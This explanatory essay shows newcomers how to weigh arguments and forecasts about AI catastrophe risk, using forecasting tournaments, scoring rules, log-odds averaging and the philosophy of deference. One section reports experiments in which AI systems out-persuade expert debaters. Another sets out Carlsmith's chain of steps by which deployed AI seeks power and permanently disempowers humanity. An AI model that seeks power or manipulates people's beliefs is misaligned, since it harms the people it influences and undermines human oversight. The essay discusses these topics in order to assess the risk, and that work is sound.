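A newcomer can avoid much of this drawback by ignoring how persuasive an argument is but still considering other kinds of evidence. A dated prediction that comes true is useful evidence even to someone who can't spot a bad argument, and so is an experiment that a second team has replicated. Alexander thinks responsible doctors do something similar, ignoring exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated the work and combined the results.

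His experience with the crackpots also suggests a test. A newcomer can read the best case for alarm one day and the best case for calm the next. If each seems obviously right when they read it, they should treat feeling convinced as very weak evidence on this subject and return to the estimate they had before reading either.

### Machines that win arguments

Persuasive arguments also now take very little effort to produce. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation with a persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes.

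The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, and the researchers paid each of them for about eight hours of preparation. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved people another 4.6 points. Among people who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

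The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI's lead over humans was also somewhat larger with people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 for those who knew more).

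The first experiment covered British policy, so the results might differ for arguments about AI risk. But the AI argued for each position because the researchers had told it to, so its success isn't evidence that the position was right. The same applies when newcomers ask a chatbot to explain why AI is dangerous, or why it isn't. They can ask for the opposite case in a separate conversation and see whether that convinces them too. Asking for short answers may also help, since the AI lost its lead when it had to be brief and slow.

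### A data scientist who couldn't decide

A degree in machine learning does not always protect people from these problems. In 2022, a data scientist in Finland with such a degree and five years of experience wrote about her long failure to form an opinion on AI risk. As a student, she had thought that people feared AI because they didn't realise it was only statistics and programming. Her professors emphasised dangers like bias, surveillance and unemployment instead. In 2018 she started going to meetings of a local group of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them take AI risk very seriously. The next year, reading recommended by someone she had met there led her to a paper on AI safety. She assumed that companies would solve the problems it listed because they needed to. This was a forecast about business incentives, which her technical training gave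 her no special ability to make.

As she became more involved in the group, she kept finding reasons not to make up her mind. She told herself that she hadn't read enough, that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway, or that other dangers were more pressing. A deadly disease escaping from a laboratory seemed much more likely to her than an AI catastrophe. Then she remembered that she wasn't a biologist, and wondered whether she believed only in catastrophes from fields she knew nothing about.

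She read two of the standard books and took a course. Afterward, she could explain why some common reassurances were wrong, but she still didn't understand what had convinced everyone else. When she asked the people around her what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had started reading about AI risk because they had always thought it was important.

Either conclusion would have been socially hard for her. If AI risk was serious, almost everyone who had taught her or worked with her was wrong. If it wasn't, the movement she had given her free time to had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. She was also afraid that her friends would think less of her for not having a coherent view. In discussions, she found herself playing a more confident person who knew the jargon and accepted the usual assumptions, and afterwards she was relieved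 that nobody had noticed. She came to think that this was stopping her from learning, because the arguments changed the opinions she was pretending to hold but not her own. When she finally asked her friends, they said they would still want her in the group even if she decided that AI risk wasn't important.

Meanwhile, people with less technical knowledge were relying on her. One told her that they now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think the risk was important. They had mistaken her hesitation for an expert's judgement.

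Hers is only one account, but other people's opinions about AI could easily depend on their friends and colleagues in the same way. A newcomer can ask what a specialist would lose by changing their mind, and then ask the same about themselves. A columnist whose readers enjoy her jokes about killer robots would lose something by becoming worried. So would a campaigner who calmed down, if all their friends were campaigners. Either may still be right, but each should check whether they have been demanding more evidence for the conclusion they would lose more by accepting.

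## How generalists, specialists and the public have scored as forecasters of AI

People relied on the Finnish data scientist's opinion because of her degree, but a degree in machine learning doesn't show that someone can predict what AI will do. A more direct test is to collect dated forecasts from different kinds of people and later check whose were closest.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

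(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores run from 0 (certain and right) to 1 (certain and wrong), and researchers average them over many questions.

For example, in 2022 a group of superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Their score on that question is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, where lower is better. Experts gave it 8.6%, which scores 0.84. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and said 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both groups. But that person would also score 0.25 on every question about an unlikely event that never happens, where a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.0005. Forecasters therefore need to be scored on many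 questions to distinguish skill from luck.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The slope of this with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Scoring forecasts of extinction is almost useless. If humanity survives to 2100, a person who gave a 3% chance of extinction scores 0.0009 and a person who gave 0.38% scores 0.00001, a difference that one ordinary question would outweigh. Researchers can only test people on smaller questions and see whether the results bear on the risk of extinction.

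### The claim that generalists beat experts

Superforecasters owe their reputation to a forecasting tournament on world events that American intelligence agencies funded in the early 2010s. People often say they beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified material by 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 for *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* and found that it doesn't support such a strong claim.

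The 30% lead came from comparing the tournament team's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market in which the analysts traded on what would happen. When the generalists also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. So a good part of the lead seems to have come from how the team combined the forecasts rather than from who made them. Leech and Yagudin also found few studies that compared generalists and experts on the same questions.

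Superforecasters did as well as people with access to secret files, which is impressive. But this result is a weaker reason to prefer a generalist's view of AI to a specialist's than the slogan suggests.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate. It ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organisers paid for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. For questions that can't be settled for decades, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

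By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the median and the 3rd percentile.

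It is hard to know how much of that gap is due to skill, because the participants had months, teammates and prize money, while the public sample were college graduates who filled in a survey. One participant, commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled spending about 90 minutes on one early forecast. A newcomer who worked that hard might do better than the public did, though nobody has tested this.

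The researchers also compared the participants with two rules that need no judgement, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat either rule. The rules had an advantage, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

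### What they got wrong about AI

Four of the questions whose answers are now known were about AI test scores. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU covers dozens of school and university subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
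| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The specialists' knowledge of AI may have helped them, but on the climate questions, experts again expected more progress than superforecasters did and were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

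In both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster technical progress than the generalists did. This helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. The four AI questions also all depended on how quickly AI models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four wrong.

The "experts" may not have known much machine learning either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. He also found that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Some pointed out that the internet had done less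 for economic growth than people had predicted.

That is a reasonable general prior, and a newcomer could easily have reasoned the same way, but on these questions it led in the wrong direction. Extrapolating a trend would at least have started from the latest measurements.

### Accuracy now and extinction later

The same participants gave very different estimates of AI risk. According to Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

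Accurate forecasters did not lean towards either end of this range, so their accuracy gives a newcomer no reason to favour one. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of several long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The exception was the public sample, whose more accurate members tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. That might mean that careful people give lower numbers, or only that people who fill in surveys carelessly give high ones.

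The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring) also tended to give lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.088%. This result deserves little weight, because nobody knows yet whether skill at reciprocal scoring goes with accuracy over decades. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters did better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

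Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high.

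### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' views closer, but neither side moved the other's views much, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results. The format may be partly to blame. Participants complained that they were arguing in comment threads with mostly anonymous strangers, and that feedback often took more than a week. McCluskey thought the effort was spread over too many questions and would rather have focused on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

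A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute dealt with several of these complaints. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to work out why. Researchers call this kind of exercise an adversarial collaboration, because people on opposite sides design the test together. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

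They looked for "cruxes", questions that will have an answer by 2030 and would change somebody's mind. One of the best they found could be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about 1 point. If the disagreement were mainly about the next few years of AI, they should have found better ones. Long discussion also failed to bring the groups much closer.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, whether through extinction or a large fall in population or wellbeing. The sceptics therefore thought AI could go badly wrong, but mostly doubted that it would happen this century and that it would be so complete.

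This gives a newcomer less reason to hope that waiting for news will settle the question. A lot can happen in AI before 2030 without proving either group wrong about extinction.

### Do people fear most what they understand least?

The Finnish data scientist had wondered whether she believed only in catastrophes from fields she knew nothing about. It is easy to imagine the worst in an unfamiliar field, while specialists know how many things would have to go wrong. If most people think as she suspected she did, outsiders should rate a danger higher than the specialists who study it.

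The tournament allows a rough test. Its best data are on nuclear weapons, because the organisers reported the forecasts of nuclear experts and of other experts separately. These are the medians for the period up to 2100 from Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

| Group | Over 10% of humanity killed | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts (13 people) | 8% | 0.55% |
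| Experts in other fields (about 45) | 8% | 0.19% |
| General existential risk experts (about 15) | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 4% | 0.074% |
| Public (478) | 10% | 2% |

These results count against the conjecture. Nuclear experts rated extinction almost three times as likely as experts in other fields did, but the two groups agreed about the smaller catastrophe. The superforecasters, who were also outsiders, were the least worried.

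Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the other dangers, except natural pathogens. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biological risk experts gave a 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens and superforecasters 0.01%, although only seven of those experts answered. For a catastrophe from natural pathogens, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 0.85%. The groups may have come so close because centuries of records exist for natural epidemics. Field's survey also counts against the conjecture, because the researchers who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned.

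The public's figures fit the conjecture better. People with no special knowledge gave the highest estimates in the table, and *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports the same ordering for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, with the public at 10%, experts at 5% and superforecasters at 1%. But the public in the tournament put extinction from AI at 2%, the same as from nuclear war. If ignorance caused the fear, one would expect AI, which few people understood in 2022, to have frightened them more than nuclear weapons, which they had known about all their lives.

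The public's numbers also change so much with the wording of the question that they can hardly be treated as estimates. When the organisers asked about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, and gave examples of very rare events, the public's estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One reason may be that people think of percentages as running from 1 to 99, so 1% feels like the smallest possible answer. Nobody tried the odds version on the experts, most of whom had thought about the subject before and whose answers might have changed less.

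As in Field's survey, the experts may already have been worried, because the organisers recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. The result therefore doesn't show that understanding a danger makes people fear it. According to commenters on the announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The commenters also reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

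Temperament may affect estimates of AI risk more than knowledge does. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. A newcomer can check for this by writing down estimates for several dangers, including some that people have studied for a long time. If all of them are far above specialists' estimates, the newcomer's estimate for AI probably reflects their temperament more than the risk from AI.

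### The expert panel

One weakness of the 2022 tournament is its age. The more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions every month to a group that includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It also surveys the public. Its results from late 2025 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

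On most questions, the groups were fairly close:

- By 2030, experts expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83.
- The panel gave a date by which at least three companies with no more than five employees would each be worth $10 billion. For a 50% chance, the public's date was the end of 2031, the experts' 2032 and the superforecasters' 2033.
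- By 2040, experts expected 7.8% of new hires at the biggest technology companies to have a year's experience or less, and superforecasters expected 10%.

When experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress, as in 2022. The public didn't consistently expect more or less progress than the other groups. It expected the fewest data centres but the earliest tiny companies, so laypeople can't correct their estimates by always moving them in the same direction.

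Most of these questions run to 2030 or 2040, and those about hiring and data centres in 2026 can't be scored until figures for the whole year are available. Only one had in effect been decided by late 2026. For that question, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which matched the median forecast for the end of 2030 and means the final answer for 2026 can't be lower.

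A reader of the post fairly objected that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier leading models had solved one each, though not all the same one. A difference of four problems is too little to judge a whole panel by. Still, the panel underestimated the next year's models, as the experts did in 2022. The published summary doesn't give the other groups' medians for 2026, so it doesn't show whether any of them did better.

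### Experts and laypeople on COVID-19

AI forecasts rarely compare specialists with the public on the same numbers, but a study of COVID-19 forecasts did. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople. They made four predictions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year, and for each one gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

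If someone judges their own uncertainty well, ranges like these should contain about three of the four correct answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, and the experts badly underestimated how large the pandemic would become. The laypeople were less accurate and even more overconfident. Even the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test did worse than the experts.

The epidemic resembled AI in that it grew quickly and most people had never lived through anything like it. But specialists in AI risk lack data and theory as good as epidemiologists have, so the study is better evidence that laypeople do badly at such forecasts than that AI experts do well.

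### Where this leaves the newcomer

The generalists who did as well as the experts were superforecasters, a small group selected for their record on many earlier questions. A newcomer has more in common with the college graduates in the survey, so the superforecasters' results don't justify a newcomer's trust in their own hunches about AI.

For a question that will be answered within a year or two, such as how well the best model will score on a test, a newcomer should start by plotting past results and extending the line. This takes an afternoon, and neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat this method overall on the 2022 questions. If several forecasters have published estimates, their median is a good second opinion. The newcomer should make their own estimate last and give it a range that feels too wide.

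Trend lines don't help with extinction, which has no earlier data points. A newcomer who wants to state a probability for it can at least check whether they have an estimate by writing it as a percentage and then, a few days later, as "1 in so many" beside the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning. If the first answer is 5% and the second is 1 in 100,000, they don't have an estimate yet, and they shouldn't base a vote or an article on either number.

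The record doesn't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% is nearer the truth. Some of the questions that come due in 2030 may help a little. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that would be further evidence that the superforecasters underestimate AI's progress. It would be much weaker evidence that they underestimate the danger, since even when told to assume AGI they put extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

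## How to weigh general knowledge against technical testimony

Suppose a newcomer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, based on how companies behave and how past technologies turned out. A machine learning researcher tells her he puts it at 25%. His estimate draws on what he knows about AI, and hers on what she knows about companies, so she needs a way to combine the two that gives more weight to the more reliable one. The numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.

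### Averaging two estimates

A standard answer from statistics is to average the two estimates on the log-odds scale, weighting each by its precision. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for 50%, −1.10 for 25% and −2.94 for 5%. On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 10% to 53%, so small probabilities don't vanish next to large ones. An estimate's precision is 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation, or roughly how far out it is likely to be. If the two log-odds are *L*₁ and *L*₂, the combined figure is

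*L* = (*L*₁/σ₁² + *L*₂/σ₂²)/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

The newcomer gives her own 5% a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, which means she is about two-thirds confident that a fully informed person would say between 1% and 19%. She gives the researcher's 25% a standard deviation of 1, for a range of 11% to 48%. She weights the two estimates by their precisions, 0.44 and 1, and gets an average of −1.67, or about 16%. If she trusts him less and gives his estimate a standard deviation of 2, its precision falls to 0.25 and the answer is about 9%.

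The standard deviations are hard to choose, but how much informed people disagree is a rough guide. The middle half of the answers in the AI Impacts survey ran from 1% to 25%, which would fit a bell curve on the log-odds scale with a standard deviation of about 2.6. When researchers differ by that much, a newcomer who gives her own estimate a standard deviation of 1.5 is claiming to know more than the researchers do. If she uses 2.6 for both estimates, she ends up halfway between them, at about 12%.

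The rule also assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. Suppose the newcomer and the researcher have been reading the same magazine articles, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The 16% she got by averaging is then no more reliable than his 25% alone. Her own estimate's share of the average should fall from 31% to 14%, which raises the answer to about 20%. Above a correlation of two thirds, her estimate should get no positive weight. A second researcher who also says 25% would raise 16% to 19% if his errors were independent, but shouldn't change it if he is repeating the first, for the same reason that ten experts can amount to fewer than two independent opinions.

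Averaging is the wrong method when each person has separate evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, considers two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles and judged them differently, averaging their log-odds equally gives a compromise of about 17%. But if each has independent evidence and both started from even odds, their combined estimate should be about 4%, lower than either expert's own, because their separate evidence against a catastrophe adds up. A newcomer therefore has to ask what each estimate is based on before combining them.

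### When the argument itself may be wrong

Experts often get a number from an argument, and the argument may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on the probability of a catastrophe really gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. To find the probability that people should act on, they use

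P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound),

where X is the catastrophe and the upright bar means "given that the argument is". P(X | unsound) is the fallback, meaning what someone would believe if the argument turned out to be worthless.

Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument looks excellent, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that if it is flawed, the probability of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the report claims.

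The formula applies both to arguments that AI risk is low and to arguments that it is high. Suppose an engineer argues that the risk is 0.1%, and the newcomer gives the argument a 90% chance of being sound and has a fallback estimate of 5%. Her estimate should be 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%. Now suppose a campaigner argues that the risk is 90%, and she gives that argument a 30% chance of being sound and has a fallback estimate of 3%. Her estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.7, or about 29%.

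Most of the 0.6% in the engineer's case comes from the chance that he is wrong, so she should spend her time on what would happen if he is. She should spend it checking the argument in the campaigner's case, because nearly all of the 29% comes from the chance that he is right.

People use general knowledge to choose the fallback, and they disagree about it a lot. Ben Garfinkel, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, observes that some very worried people seem to start near 50%, because they ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. He starts with a low probability and expects others to give him reasons to raise it. With a fallback of 50%, the engineer's argument leaves the newcomer at about 5% and the campaigner's at 62%. Two people with different fallbacks can therefore agree about every argument they have heard and still reach very different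 probabilities.

Garfinkel also explains why people stay worried about dangers that are hard to analyse. Someone who first hears of a possible catastrophe might give it a 10% chance, and expect that understanding it better would make them less worried nine times out of ten. Researchers have gained much of that understanding for climate change but not for misaligned AI, so the initial worry about AI remains.

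Ord and colleagues judge whether an argument is sound by dividing it into theory, model and calculation, each of which can fail separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out one isotope's contribution, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A newcomer can't check the theory, model or calculation behind an argument about AI, but she can ask whether anyone has checked each of them.

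Longer technical arguments have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that it would almost certainly not destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of error, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the safety case. Any observer has to be on a planet that survived, so the Earth's survival so far was weaker evidence of safety than people had assumed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low.

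A second, independent argument helps a great deal. Suppose the newcomer finds another reason to believe the engineer's figure of 0.1% and gives it an 80% chance of being sound. The chance that both arguments fail is then 2%, and her own estimate drops from 0.6% to 0.2%.

This formula averages probabilities, while the precision rule averages log-odds. Averaging 0.1% and 20% gives about 10%, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.6%. The formula is right when one of two things is true and nobody knows which, as with an argument that is either sound or not. Averaging log-odds is better for two rough measurements of the same thing. Opinions about AI risk partly fit both cases. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, its author, Alex Bates, calls averaging log-odds a sound default but grants a reasonable case for the simple average.

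### Weighing each link separately

A researcher may know far more than the newcomer about how training shapes a model but no more about regulators. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule to each of the five links instead of to the final answer. Each probability in the table assumes that everything above it has already happened.

| Link | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers build AI that could cause a catastrophe | 0.8 |
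| Training | It doesn't do what its developers intend | 0.4 |
| Caution | Somebody deploys it anyway | 0.7 |
| Correction | Institutions fail to correct the problem in time | 0.6 |
| Harm | The damage is catastrophic | 0.5 |

The product is about 6.7%. If the newcomer changes only the training link, from 0.4 to 0.1, the product falls to about 1.7%. One technical mistake could therefore make her estimate wrong by a factor of four, even if she is right about companies, governments and everything else.

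Suppose the researcher puts training at 0.1 and, because he thinks his colleagues are careful, caution at 0.3. On training, the newcomer gives herself a standard deviation of 1.5 and him 0.75, and the weighted average is 0.14. On caution, she gives herself 0.75 and him 1.5, because she has spent a career watching companies handle hazards, and her estimate falls only from 0.7 to 0.62. The product of all the links is then about 2.1%. If she had deferred to him on both training and caution, it would have been 0.7%.

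General knowledge can deserve a very high weight. *Deference for Bayesians* gives the example of studies that found no benefit from Covid lockdowns. Germs pass from person to person, so keeping people out of a crowded pub must reduce the spread, and the studies are more likely to be wrong than germ theory. A newcomer knows nothing about AI that is as well established as germ theory, but her belief that competing companies skimp on precautions nobody can see is fairly well supported. A researcher's impression that his own colleagues are careful shouldn't change it much.

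### The objection to long chains

Many people think that multiplying a series of probabilities makes a risk look smaller than it is. The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by Joe Carlsmith about AI that seeks power in ways its developers didn't intend. He gave the following probabilities for the period up to 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

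- It becomes possible and affordable to build capable AI that makes plans and understands power: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build it: 80%.
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
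- That is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. When he tried low and high values for each step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith lists three ways such a chain can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. They may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the final estimate, and ten steps at 80% each come to 11%. A catastrophe may also happen by a route that skips some of the steps, which makes the product a lower bound.

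Estimating the chance that several steps all happen, without updating on the earlier ones, can give a figure that is much too low. Suppose the world is equally likely to be a dangerous one, in which each of five steps has a 90% chance, or a safe one, in which each has a 30% chance. Somebody who doesn't know which world they are in should give the first step 60%. If they also give the other four 60%, the product is about 8%, but the true probability is about 30%, because in the dangerous world all five steps usually happen. Once the first step has happened, the dangerous world is three times as likely as the safe one, so the second step should get 75%. By the same reasoning, the third should get 84%, and the last two 88% and 89%.

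The reply is that multiplying the probabilities is sound, but people put the wrong numbers into it. A catastrophe that requires five things to happen still requires all five when someone estimates its probability in a single guess. Carlsmith points out that a short argument can hide the steps it depends on. The bias can also run the other way, since a person who lists five things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each 80%, will conclude that doom is about twice as likely as survival.

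A newcomer who has estimated a risk as a chain of steps can test the estimate by redoing it with fewer steps, and then as a list of what has to go right. Carlsmith did both. If the versions give very different probabilities, she should check whether she judged each step as if the earlier ones had already happened.

### Deferring, splitting the difference and holding out

Philosophers have argued about how far you should move towards someone who disagrees with you. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) distinguishes an adviser you treat as a guru, whose way of judging evidence you adopt completely, from a peer, whose conclusions should get the same weight as your own. David Christensen defends a similar view with an example in which two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither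 has reason to assume that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less sure of their answers.

Elga argues that refusing to give a peer's judgment equal weight to your own leads to an absurd result. If you could assume in every disagreement that the mistake was probably your peer's, then after enough disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge, without ever checking who was right.

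Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was harming the Japanese economy by creating too little money, although highly qualified people ran it. The bank later changed its policy, and he thinks the results proved him right. He wouldn't second-guess a share price, because anyone who knew better could make money by correcting it. Nobody could make money by correcting the Bank of Japan, and its governors lost little by being wrong. So he thinks people should look at how well a particular institution corrects its mistakes instead of following a general rule about humility.

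This is good advice, but it supports less independence than it seems to. On monetary policy, Yudkowsky sided with some economists against others, so he still relied on experts. A newcomer who applies his test to AI risk will find that nobody profits from correcting a mistaken estimate of extinction. That is a reason to trust the experts less, but nothing corrects her own estimate either. She would need evidence that she estimates the risk better than the people she disagrees with, and being sure she has it isn't enough, because cranks are sure too.

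The precision rule covers all three policies. The newcomer should defer if the expert's standard deviation is far smaller than hers, split the difference if the two are equal, and keep her own view if hers is far smaller. She may need all three policies for different links.

A newcomer can't defer completely to two experts at once. Schwarz explains a result about this that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow proved. Suppose someone would adopt Anna's probability if they heard only hers, adopt Ben's if they heard only his, and average the two if they heard both. Suppose also that neither expert ever says less than 1%. When Anna says 1%, Ben sometimes says more, which puts the average above 1%. So a listener who hears only Anna's 1% should expect a figure somewhat above that, which contradicts the plan to adopt hers. The plan works only if Anna and Ben are certain to agree. A newcomer who has heard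 one expert should not move all the way to that expert's number, because she knows that another expert disagrees.

It also helps to separate how likely something seems "by my lights" from how likely it seems after taking other people's views into account, as *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests. A person might say 80% for the first and 60% for the second. The first is usually more useful to tell other people. If everyone reports only the second, each opinion gets counted several times, and a group can seem to agree when its members have only averaged one another's views.

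### More evidence or better judgement

Whether to adopt an expert's probability also depends on what makes them an expert. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes experts who have more evidence than you ("database experts") from experts who are better at judging what evidence shows ("analyst experts").

An engineer who has read an AI company's unpublished test results has more evidence than a newcomer. If the engineer also knows everything the newcomer knows and is a sensible judge, the newcomer can adopt the engineer's probability. A good statistician who has never worked at an AI company may have less evidence than the newcomer but judge it better. The statistician's probability leaves out whatever only the newcomer knows, so the newcomer should share that knowledge before adopting the statistician's answer. Elga similarly advises believing what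 a guru would believe if the guru had your extra evidence.

It helps to ask what the engineer believed before she saw the test results. Suppose the newcomer gives odds of 2 to 1 that a model is unsafe. The engineer gives odds of only 1 to 2, but hers were 1 to 6 before the results tripled them. If the newcomer trusts the engineer's reading of the tests but not her starting point, and the newcomer's own estimate doesn't depend on those tests, she should triple her odds to 6 to 1. Her probability that the model is unsafe would rise from 67% to 86%, even though the engineer is less worried than she is.

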